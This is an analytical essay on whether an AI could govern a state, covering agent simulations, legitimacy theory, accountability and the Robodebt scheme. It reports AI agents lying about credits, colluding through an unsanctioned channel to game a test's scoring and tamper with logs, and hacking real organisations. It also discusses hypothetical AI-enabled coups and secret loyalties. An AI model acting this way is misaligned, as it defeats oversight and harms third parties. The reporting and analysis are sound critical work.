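The Claude town had a full population and no crimes, and it put 58 proposals to the vote. But 98 per cent of the votes were in favour, which Emergence AI describes as a rubber-stamp dynamic. Akkil and colleagues also found more confirmed deception there than in any other town. In 18 cases, a resident begged for credits and claimed to have none when the town's ledger showed that it had some. There were fewer separate episodes, because a plea to five neighbours counts as five cases.

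Emergence AI also reports that Claude agents, which were peaceful when living only with each other, turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence for this is slight. The two Claude agents there committed three violations in 8,168 actions, and all three were by one agent after another agent had twice burned down its home. Living in the mixed town seems to have improved the behaviour of Grok agents, which broke the rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions there, compared with 4.6 per cent in their own town.

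The company ran each town several times and says the broad pattern held, but its figures come from one run of each. The ten residents of a town trade, fight and retaliate against one another, so each town is closer to a single observation than to ten independent tests. The crime count is also uncertain, since Akkil and colleagues give 237 for the mixed town rather than 352. The models were cheaper versions rather than the companies' best, and some of the roles encouraged conflict. The "conflict mediator", for example, was told to "manufacture productive conflict".

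The towns show that, under the same laws, one model's town can be orderly while another's has constant arson. They can't establish how often either would happen or which company's models are safest, and Emergence AI doesn't claim they can. The towns also had no armies, so they reveal less about military decisions than a simulated nuclear crisis would.

### When agents exceeded their permissions

AI agents have also broken rules on real systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with the safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately communicated through an unsanctioned channel. They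 spent days working together on ways to make the test's scoring system accept cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

METR found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. For the investigation, three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to beSpacific (2026), which reposted the opening of the report.

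After reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic reported in July that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The incidents spanned six runs, according to TechSpot. They began when Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access and asked it to break into a fictional target. The test environment was in fact connected to the internet.

By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Its assessment that month judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the company's warning, made about the first three cases, against drawing firm conclusions from isolated incidents that were not part of a controlled experiment.

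Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a governing AI exceeded its instructions that often, the invented country, with 100,000 administrative decisions a day, would have about four cases daily. The comparison is crude, because the runs were hacking exercises without the safeguards in Anthropic's public models, and issuing a permit is a very different task. Still, a failure rate that looks tiny in testing can mean failures every day in a national executive.

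The mistaken belief about the simulation doesn't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions there too.

METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of the most serious ones.

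In many of these cases the agents were trying hard to complete a task and treated a limit as an obstacle. That is a bad trait in an executive, because limits are often the most important part of an instruction. Suppose a health minister asks a governing AI to shorten waiting lists without using patients' private records. If the AI shortens the lists by using the records, it improves the figures but seriously breaches the law.

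### Why good performance isn't enough

Supporters of a governing AI might argue that if it outperforms ministers, it can be trusted with their office. This assumes that the AI does outperform them, that it would keep doing so once in power, and that better performance is enough to justify trust.

None of the studies above compared an AI with ministers. Le and colleagues compared models with a statistical rule, and Shi and colleagues used simple allocation rules. A current model might well beat a newly appointed minister at predicting whom a tariff will hurt. But much of a minister's job involves decisions that nobody can score without first deciding what the country should value, such as whether to spend more on pensions and less on schools.

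Even if an AI won a fair comparison, its record might not carry over to office, because holding office changes the conditions. In the token game, a salary led three models to start trading favours. In Emergence AI's towns, Grok behaved quite differently depending on its neighbours. A governing AI would deal with lobbyists, rival agencies and other companies' agents, who would all have reasons to influence it. A test that leaves them out is weak evidence of how the AI would respond to them.

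The last assumption is the weakest. Skill makes a system better at achieving whatever it pursues, including things the people it works for don't want. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous partly because they were skilled. If an AI is misaligned, its ability to outperform ministers is a reason not to give it their job.

One reply is that voters can't inspect a human candidate's motives either, and often elect corrupt leaders. In some ways an AI is easier to examine, because researchers can run tests on it that no human candidate would agree to. They can put the same model through a thousand simulated crises, offer it a bribe in half of them and compare the results. It would be unfair to require an AI to prove it is perfectly honest while accepting a politician's word.

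The reply is right that an AI doesn't have to be perfect. But societies let ministers govern because other people can obstruct them, not because anyone has verified their motives. A minister who wants to steal usually needs help from officials, and one of them may refuse or call a journalist. The minister can also lose an election or go to prison.

A government run by many copies of one model might have much less of this protection, because the copies could share the same faults. The single-model groups that never replaced a manager and the Claude town's near-unanimous votes are both some evidence of this. The agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, but hundreds of others took part. In the supervised arrangement, technicians and an off switch are meant to provide resistance from outside, but they will help only if the technicians can see enough of what the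 system is doing and the system accepts being switched off.

A cautious state could have an AI draft decisions for several years while ministers kept making the actual ones, and then compare the two. This would test the AI's competence well but its alignment less well, because ministers would be reading the drafts during the trial, and the country would need to trust the AI most with decisions that nobody reads.

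## Legitimacy: would a competent AI have the right to rule?

Suppose the invented country runs that trial for ten years, and the AI's drafts turn out better than the ministers' decisions on every measure. The AI also stays within its instructions, even when nobody is checking. The country would be foolish to ignore its advice. But the cabinet now wants to make the AI's orders binding, so that a shopkeeper who disobeys one can go to prison. Giving good advice doesn't normally entitle anyone to that kind of power over other people.

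Legitimacy is the right to rule. Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) divides this right into authority and a narrower kind of legitimacy. Authority is the moral power to give people duties by issuing commands. Legitimacy in the narrower sense is moral permission to issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. If a governing AI without authority raises income tax, its order creates no duty to pay. If it also lacks this permission, the state does wrong by jailing people who refuse.

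An AI may not be the kind of thing that can hold a right. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, avoid this problem by asking about the people who design, deploy and use automated systems. Saying that an AI has the right to rule can then mean that these people have the right to install it and enforce its decisions on everyone else.

### Popularity and good results

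Stone and Mittelstadt complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. Acceptance depends on people's beliefs, which can be mistaken. Volkswagen and Enron were respected companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems because software looks objective and people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day. Albanians who get all their certificates from Diella on time may come to feel that it belongs in the government, but that feeling would not show that its role is legitimate.

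Acceptance still matters in practice, because a government struggles to get people to comply when they reject it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief that power is rightful, and warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy.

Good results don't by themselves give an AI the right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt ask who holds power, how they use it and for what ends, as Lazar does in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). Accuracy and fairness describe how an AI governs but don't explain why it should be the one governing. Similarly, even if you would manage a friend's money much better than your friend does, you have no right to take over the bank account.

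The example is persuasive, but the friend is the obvious person to decide about their own money, while nobody has an obvious claim to decide about a national budget. Somebody has to decide, and competence might be a reasonable way to choose who.

### The argument from competence

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends the service conception, a theory on which competence can create authority. You already have reasons for action, including your duties to other people. Someone normally has authority over you if you would act on those reasons better by treating their directives as binding than by relying on your own judgment. You then follow the directive instead of weighing it against your own opinion.

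For example, a farmer has a duty not to pollute the river her neighbours drink from. A governing AI tracks the rainfall and every farm upstream, and it orders her not to spread fertiliser before Thursday. If she pollutes less by obeying such orders than by guessing for herself, she has a duty to obey, possibly even in a week when the AI gets the weather wrong. This is the best argument for AI rule because it rests on the farmer's own reasons and doesn't require her to serve the AI's purposes.

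The argument for obeying experts would give an AI authority over only some people, and only on some subjects. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, develops a detailed version of this argument before rejecting it, and he defines expertise relative to a particular person and subject. The AI might have authority over a farmer about fertiliser but none over the hydrologist next door, whereas a state claims authority over both.

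Viehoff's main objection is that people must be able to identify the expert. If the farmer is as likely to pick a bad adviser as to misjudge the rain, obeying advisers won't help her. In a country with deep political disagreements, he argues, citizens either have no reason to obey experts as a matter of policy or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gets general authority. Raz accepts a related condition. As Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, people must be able to form reliable beliefs that an authority is legitimate.

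An AI might meet this condition better than a human expert. It could publish thousands of dated forecasts about river pollution, and the farmer could compare them with what happened. But no record of forecasts could show what the country ought to value. The service conception therefore supports giving an AI authority over some technical matters, which is much less than an executive's power.

Even on technical matters, the farmer may not owe the AI complete deference. Quigley argues that people would do better with a habit of obeying the state, provided they can break it when something is clearly wrong. If so, a theory that justifies authority by its benefits can justify only that habit. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, makes the deeper criticism that the benefits of obeying someone are "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. You might save more for retirement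 by doing whatever your neighbour tells you, which would make it prudent to listen, but that wouldn't give your neighbour any standing to demand that you save.

### What makes the AI boss?

The older argument for expert rule is that some political decisions are better than others, and some people know better than the rest which ones those are, so they should rule. It doesn't depend on what each citizen gains from obeying. Estlund calls such a system epistocracy. He accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

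Estlund supports this with a comparison to religion. If one religion is true, its believers know something important that others don't. Yet they can't justify coercing atheists by appealing to its doctrines, because atheists can reasonably doubt them. In his view, a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one race should rule another, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify.

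Estlund thinks the quality of decisions still matters, and that democracy has authority partly because it does better than chance. If fairness were enough, a country could choose its laws by tossing a coin, which gives everyone the same lack of influence. He compares democracy to a jury trial. Because trials tend to get the answer right, the verdict binds the jailer even when the jury is wrong. Democracy needs to be the best of the procedures that people can generally accept, not the most accurate procedure there is, so he could concede that an AI would decide better and still deny it the right to rule.

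The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a ruling majority bosses people around just as much as a panel of experts would. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agrees that majorities boss people and allows that some bosses can be legitimate, but denies that knowing best makes them legitimate. Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us", and that the acceptability test seems close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

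A long enough record of success could weaken Estlund's objection. If a governing AI had correctly predicted the effects of every policy for fifty years, it would be hard to call doubts about its forecasts reasonable. But a person could accept every forecast and still object to how the AI weighs liberty against safety. Estlund's objection would still apply to questions like that, however good the AI's record.

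### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, adapts the debate about experts to software. By algocracy he means a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do in public decision-making, even if officials formally remain in charge. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
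2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes it harder for people to do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise rests on moral equality. Danaher argues that if the state may coerce you, you must be able to examine the factors behind its decisions. Telling a taxpayer that a program picks out likely tax evaders isn't enough, because she can't dispute its decisions without knowing what it counts as suspicious.

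To support the second premise, he points out that companies and governments keep their software secret and that machine-learning systems generate rules that no programmer chose. Programs also interact, so even an expert may not understand the whole system. His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each product wherever there is space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. He fears that citizens could end up in the same position with their government.

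Human reviewers might not help, because they may not understand the system, and if they do, everyone else has to take their word for it. Danaher thinks relying on such reviewers merely replaces rule by algorithms with rule by experts. In the invented country, the experts would be the fifty technicians.

He calls this a threat because he doesn't think it settles the matter. He judges legitimacy by results as well as procedures, and he allows that software may be less biased than officials. A state could lose some legitimacy through opacity and gain some through better decisions.

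Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity delegitimises a government only when it leads the government to violate its obligations to the public and the public's rights. For example, an official who refuses a building permit without giving reasons may fail in a duty to the applicant and leave her unable to appeal. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to such constraints in the relevant way, so standards designed for human rulers apply to them with less force. He concludes that critics of algocracy need a new argument, not that algocracy is legitimate.

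Volkov is probably right that opacity matters because of its consequences. But even if an AI has no duties, the people who use it and enforce its decisions still have them. A minister who owes an applicant reasons still owes them after handing the file to a machine, and the police officer who stops the building work has duties too. Most of the familiar standards apply again when the question is whether these people may enforce the AI's decisions, which is the question Stone and Mittelstadt ask.

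### What citizens must be able to know

Lazar is more precise about what citizens need to understand. Under his publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority.

Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of their names. A stranger then orders you to pick up rubbish that you didn't drop. The stranger may be a constable, but has no way to prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority, because part of having authority is that people can recognise it.

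He also imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. This person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A nation that follows an AI's orders without knowing the reasons for them is in a similar position, even if the results are good.

Citizens need to know which rules the system applied and on what evidence, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it. They don't need an explanation of the mathematics inside the model. When a lawsuit revealed that Australia's Robodebt scheme had relied on averaging people's incomes, critics could attack that rule without understanding the code. The duty to explain is owed mainly to the whole political community, so someone whose claim the system handled correctly can still complain that nobody can find out how it handles claims.

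Critics of such requirements say that accuracy matters more. They argue that a patient would rather have a drug that works for unknown reasons than an inferior one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that medicine has randomised trials and doctors who want what their patients want, while governments often lack both trials and shared aims. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software predicts another crime, nobody will learn whether the defendant would have committed it if released.

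A more damaging objection is that citizens may be unable to use the explanations they get. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that common ways of explaining algorithms promise to empower people but leave them dependent on AI experts and officials. If the invented country's AI published two clear pages on why it cut fuel subsidies, a citizen could disagree with the reasons given but would have to ask a technician whether they were the real ones. Lazar's requirement can be met only if someone independent of the government can check the reasons and citizens have grounds to believe that person's report.

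### Would a people lose something by being governed well?

Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by experts, don't work against an AI that decides better than any human. The objection that epistocracy ranks some citizens above others, for example, is much weaker when the ruler isn't a citizen. He proposes a new objection, that under any form of epistocracy a people as a whole lacks adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement, even though individuals could still do admirable things.

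When a country abolishes slavery after decades of petitions and lost votes, its people can take some credit for the abolition, as well as blame for the delay. If an AI had issued the same law, the country would still have improved, but its people would have done little to bring that about.

But the enslaved would surely have preferred the AI if it had acted thirty years sooner. It seems wrong to make them wait so that their fellow citizens can achieve something. Donahue's objection is more convincing when delay does little harm or when reasonable people disagree about the right answer. It gives a country a reason to keep some important decisions for itself, but it isn't clear that an AI lacks the right to make a decision merely because the people would have learned from making it.

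### Three test cases

The theories give different verdicts on three cases in which an AI governs well. In the first, citizens install the AI by referendum and can remove it at any general election. In the second, the AI explains every decision clearly and truthfully, but no minister, court or parliament can change any of them. In the third, it replaces a corrupt dictatorship without a vote. Most of the verdicts in the table are inferences from the theories, not the philosophers' own judgments.

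| Theory | Voted in and removable | Explained but unalterable | Replaces a dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz | Legitimate where people do better by obeying | Same | Same |
| Estlund | Probably legitimate | Illegitimate | Illegitimate |
| Danaher | Legitimacy reduced | Legitimacy greatly reduced | Better than before, still deficient |
| Volkov | Opacity alone doesn't decide | No opacity to object to | Opacity alone doesn't decide |
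| Lazar | Legitimate if citizens can check it | Illegitimate | Illegitimate, perhaps permissible for a time |
| Donahue | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed |

**Voted in and removable.** The vote matters most to people who think power needs authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt consider two other sources of authorisation. Individual consent fails because people can't realistically opt out of important services, let alone a state. Principles that no reasonable person would reject are too general to settle practical questions, such as how many harmless defendants a court may detain to hold one who is dangerous. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about voting because it gives everyone equal influence even when they disagree.

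Estlund could agree if the elections are generally acceptable and do better than chance. The AI's authority would then come from the vote, not its expertise. For Raz, the vote matters only if it helps keep the AI's directives good. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which means little if uninformed and which people must be able to withdraw. Voters would therefore need reliable information about the AI's conduct before each election, and the small group with the off switch would have to act on the result.

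The remaining doubts concern the years between elections. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an assistant whose employer has told them to make even important decisions alone. The assistant does nothing wrong by deciding, but the employer may still feel that something is missing. He suggests that a community could let an AI devise policies and then authorise them, perhaps by voting, as long as its members understand them. Citizens can't vote on 20 cabinet-level orders a day, but a parliament could vote on the policies behind them. That would also partly meet Danaher's and Donahue's objections. It would leave the AI with much less power, and it assumes that people keep enough influence over the years to use their vote.

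Suppose an AI government fully explained its decisions but citizens could not change them. The explanations would remove the problem of opacity, so Volkov's dispute with Danaher would no longer apply. They would not satisfy Danaher, whose first premise requires participation as well as understanding. Lazar requires that people can challenge decisions and ultimately replace those in power. By that standard the government would be illegitimate, and its explanations would only let citizens establish this. For Estlund, even proof that every decision was correct would not show what makes the AI boss.

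This arrangement could be legitimate only under Raz's theory, since good explanations help people see that they do better by obeying. Supreme courts also explain their final decisions, as a defender might add, but a legislature can usually change the law that a court applied, or a country can amend its constitution. Here nobody can do either, so if the AI's values and the citizens' diverge, the citizens can read the AI's explanations but can't change its decisions.

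**Replacing a dictatorship.** The dictator had de facto authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes from the right to rule. Removing him therefore violates no right to rule, but it doesn't give his successor one either. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) starts from the view that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. An AI that took over without a vote would not meet it. Even under Raz's theory, being better than the dictator doesn't count in the AI's favor, because the relevant comparison is with how well people would act on their own judgment.

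Still, the two governments are not equally bad. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss the law against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime was illegitimate, but it could be justified in enforcing that law because preventing murder was important enough. An AI that stopped a dictator's secret police and paid the hospitals could be justified in the same way without having the right to rule.

Lazar limits this kind of justification to cases where nobody can achieve a comparable good by less objectionable means. An AI might meet that test in the first months, when the country has no electoral roll and the dictator's officials still run the courts. It can no longer meet the test once the country can hold an election, because the citizens could then choose a government themselves or vote to keep the AI.

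## Accountability: who answers for the decisions and for the people who run the system?

Elections let citizens judge a government every few years, but someone whose benefits stop by mistake needs an answer much sooner, from a particular person or office. Accountability provides that answer. In the political scientist Mark Bovens's widely used definition, it is a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. For example, a minister explains a failed vaccine purchase to parliament, which can force the minister to resign.

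A governing AI could explain its decisions. Engin and colleagues call this answerability, meaning that people can log a system's outputs, inspect its logic and audit its performance. They argue that accountability also requires a person or institution that bears responsibility and that others can sanction, remove or overrule.

People can overrule and remove an AI, as they can a minister, but removing it only prevents further mistakes. A minister who could lose office over a scandal has a reason to be careful beforehand, and a ministry can compensate people afterwards. An AI owns nothing, so it can't pay compensation. Developers could try to make an AI careful by training it to fear being switched off, but that would give it a motive to stop people from switching it off.

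### Four candidates

Suppose the invented country's AI closes a port during an outbreak and hospitals run out of insulin. The health minister could have blocked the order. The agency that operates the system chose its data, the company that built it knew most about its faults, and the legislature gave it the power to close ports. Each also has an excuse. The minister had 20 orders to read that day, the agency followed the law, the company didn't decide how the government would use its product, and the legislators couldn't have foreseen the case. Engin and colleagues warn that responsibility is lost in this way when designers, buyers, deployers and overseers all blame one another.

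Courts have begun to reject some of these excuses. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. That year, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a company selling AI recruitment software had acted as an employer's agent, so vendors may be liable as well. The paper also argues that deployers can't escape liability by calling an AI unpredictable, because unpredictability is part of the risk they accepted.

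They still see a "legal attribution gap". Technical records can show that an agent had permission to use a database, but not who is legally responsible for what it did there. They propose a registry that ties every agent to a legal person. A state could similarly assign responsibilities before it switches the system on. The minister would answer to parliament for each order, the agency would compensate people, the vendor would pay for defects it hid or should have found, and voters would judge the legislators who delegated the power. The minister's role would be the hardest to put into practice, because it is unfair to punish someone for an order they had no time to consider.

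### What administrative law already does

States have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than their supervisors. Legislators create an environmental agency because they can't judge the safe level of a pollutant, and for the same reason they struggle to tell whether the agency has judged it well. The agency may also drift from its mandate, perhaps because the industry it regulates has captured it. Caputo (2025) draws lessons from how American administrative law handles these problems in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. The paper concerns decisions about governing AI, such as setting risk thresholds, but the legal doctrines come from ordinary government and apply at least as naturally to an AI that governs.

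Caputo says a state should delegate for specific, limited purposes where the delegate's expertise is worth having. Two doctrines restrict what Congress may delegate. It must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must delegate explicitly on "major questions" of great significance. An instruction to keep hospital waits under 12 weeks within a fixed budget would give an AI such a principle, while "govern well" would not. The major questions doctrine would stop the AI from relying on a vague phrase about public health to confine people to their homes. But the intelligible principle test is weaker than it sounds, since the Supreme Court has not used it to strike down a federal law since the 1930s.

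The remaining lessons concern procedure. A judge may not know the safe level of a pollutant, but can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones it made up later. Agencies must also publish proposed rules and consider public comments, which often contain local knowledge. Caputo would require AIs to give reasons and respond to the public in the same way, and suggests human approval for unusually large changes. Caputo is also hopeful that tools for inspecting a model's reasoning could eventually offer a better guarantee than courts get from human agencies.

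An AI is easier to review than an official in one respect, because a court could rerun the same case with only the applicant's nationality changed. In other respects the analogy with an agency fails. When judges doubt an agency's reasons, they can read its emails and question its staff under oath. An AI's stated reason is another output of the same system, and so are its answers to further questions. Public consultation also takes months, while the invented country's AI drafts 20 orders a day.

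The biggest difference between an agency and a governing AI is that an agency has a single mandate and many rivals. If a health ministry underestimates the cost of a plan, the finance ministry has good reason to point it out. A governing AI would do the work of both ministries, so the disagreement that now exposes many errors could disappear. Caputo accepts that administrative law fits AI poorly in many areas and offers its lessons as a starting point.

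### Decisions that a human has to make

Engin and colleagues would reserve some decisions for humans whatever the procedure. This "non-delegable core" includes decisions involving fundamental rights, coercion or irreversible harm, as well as moral judgments that depend on context and that nobody can fully specify in advance. A human has to be directly involved in making these decisions, because supervising from a distance or reviewing the result isn't enough.

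The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make some decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. The argument for the core doesn't depend on any shortcoming in machines, so it would still hold if they improved. Engin and colleagues expect improvement to make the problem worse, because people find it harder to second-guess a system that is usually right.

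One objection is that if humans write the rules, the decisions made under them are human decisions. The reply is that decisions in the core are exactly those that rules can't settle in advance. Another objection is that a second AI could check the first. The reply is that this would lengthen the chain of authority, but the chain still wouldn't end in a person who can be responsible.

A tax penalty is coercive, so their definition, read literally, would require a human to decide every one. That seems excessive for a fixed fine for filing late, because the law sets the amount and the taxpayer can get the money back. The reply about rules also fails for this fine, since the legislators did decide the case when they wrote the rule. A penalty for dishonesty is different because someone has to judge what the taxpayer knew.

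Deportation meets all four criteria and is the clearest case for the core. A person may lose their home and family, the police will use force, and a refugee sent back to a country that tortures dissidents may not survive to appeal. But an official's presence protects the refugee only if the official can judge the case independently, rather than just confirm the AI's assessment that the applicant is lying.

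A national lockdown also belongs in the core. A cabinet can meet within hours, so speed is a weak reason to leave the decision to an AI. The difficulty comes afterwards, when thousands of people a day ask for exemptions. Deciding whether someone may visit a dying parent clearly requires moral judgment in context, so the state would need many officials to handle these requests when it had the fewest to spare.

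Cutting the budget for rural clinics by 3 per cent is the hardest case. The cut uses no force, and the government can restore the money next year. But some patients will die in the meantime, and deciding that they should bear the cut rather than, say, commuters is a moral judgment that no formula can settle. If that puts the cut in the core, nearly every cabinet decision belongs there too. Engin and colleagues add a category for harm that builds up over many decisions, which people with the power to correct it must monitor continuously. That might suit a series of small cuts, but a large one looks like a major question in Caputo's sense, which the legislature ought to decide.

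The core is therefore too broad for minor decisions, since it includes routine fines, but persuasive for major ones. The invented country could respect it and still automate most of its 100,000 daily decisions, but it would have to give most of the 20 orders back to ministers. The AI would then administer the country and advise its government rather than govern.

### How Robodebt survived its warnings

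Keeping people in charge doesn't guarantee accountability either. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran in various forms for four years, even though the country had ministers, a parliament, an ombudsman, a tribunal and courts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated why. The software was not AI, and the Commission described it as a rigid set of rules that would stay in place until people changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

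Officials had compared welfare records with tax data for years. They used to pick out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files annually, and a compliance officer would check each file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. The new scheme targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Software sent the recipients letters telling them to explain any discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or confirmed the annual figure, the software spread their income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

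Averaging annual income produced false debts because benefits depended on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job would have an annual income of 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000. The software would divide that by the 26 fortnights in a year and treat them as earning A$1,000 a fortnight while they were unemployed and properly on benefits.

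The main human check officials removed was the compliance officer's investigation. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistleblower said staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already provided. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

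Plenty of people saw the problem. The table follows the Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

| When | Source of the warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no new law was needed |
| 2015 | Pilot in which only about 40 per cent of people made contact | Officials expanded the scheme without a proper evaluation |
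| December 2016 to January 2017 | Welfare groups and the press | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman's questions about legality | Officials misled the Ombudsman, who then endorsed the scheme |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members who overturned debts | The department corrected those cases and carried on |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice | Nobody finalised it or acted on it |
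| 2019 | Two Federal Court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice | The government stopped relying on averaging alone |

The warnings failed partly because the people under scrutiny controlled the information. A former official told the Commission that the 2014 legal advice was "black and white", as SBS reported, but Cabinet never saw it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman did investigate, but its *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* describes the debts as accurate based on the information the department had at the time. That is a poor test when the information is an annual total and the law requires fortnightly figures. Technicians who check only whether a governing AI follows its design could make the same mistake.

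Officials could also settle complaints one at a time without changing the system. The tribunal's first-level decisions weren't published, so one person's win didn't help others. In the first of the two court cases, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. Its managers measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved. The government eventually wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts and refunded the A$746 million that about 381,000 people had already paid.

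Few individuals faced consequences. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department and one by misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison failed in his ministerial responsibility. The anti-corruption investigators applied a narrower legal test and also judged his conduct more leniently.

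Robodebt was one of 51 proposals from Morrison's portfolio in that year's budget, and the committee of ministers that considered them worked mostly from summaries. The investigators concluded that ministers with so much business had to rely on their departments. A minister supervising a governing AI would have an even better excuse. If relying on a department is a defence, relying on the system will probably become one too, and there may be no dishonest official behind the system to blame instead.

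The investigators thought that competent independent legal advice, an inexpensive check, would very likely have stopped the scheme before it began. Australia has since tightened its rules on the legal advice that accompanies budget proposals. The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a consistent law on automated decisions and a body to audit them. According to an April opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), nothing had come of this, and people who appeal against some newer automated assessments can only get an order for the system to decide again. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms give individuals better protection but do little about the structural causes.

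### The people who run the system

A supporter of AI government could point out that Robodebt's software worked as programmed, while people concealed the legal advice. An honest AI that sent every legal opinion to Cabinet would have done better. But someone has to decide which documents the AI reads, what it reports and to whom, and in the invented country technicians make those decisions.

Whoever can alter the AI's instructions shares in every power the AI holds. A technician who slightly raised the weight given to travel times in hospital funding could move money to rural districts, where one party's voters live, without issuing an order that anyone could challenge. The people who control the off switch have a cruder power. If they can stop tomorrow's pensions, they can bargain with parliament without ever using the switch. Both groups would hold this power without being elected. Staff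 can also misuse more ordinary access, as prosecutors allege happened with tenders at AKSHI, the Albanian agency behind Diella.

In the worst case, such people could take over the state. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note that coups have always needed many helpers, any of whom may refuse. AI could do the helpers' work, and the paper describes three ways this could let a small group seize power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, persuade and hack. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario where a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to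 a new system and gradually use it to consolidate power.

These arguments are hypothetical, since no one has carried out such a coup. The supervised arrangement makes one harder because the armed forces stay under human command. But the invented country has already replaced most of the officials who might refuse an unlawful order, and its AI still directs the tax office and the police. A secret loyalty would be especially dangerous there because the same system runs every ministry. The conspirators might not need a coup, since they could leave the elected government in place and influence its decisions.

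### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to split authority. Suppose five people hold keys to the AI's instructions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. If any one of them can change the instructions, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If a change requires three keys, the chance that at least three keyholders are corrupt is about 0.1 per cent. This calculation assumes that the keyholders are independent. It fails if one minister picks all five, so parliament, the courts and the opposition should appoint them separately.

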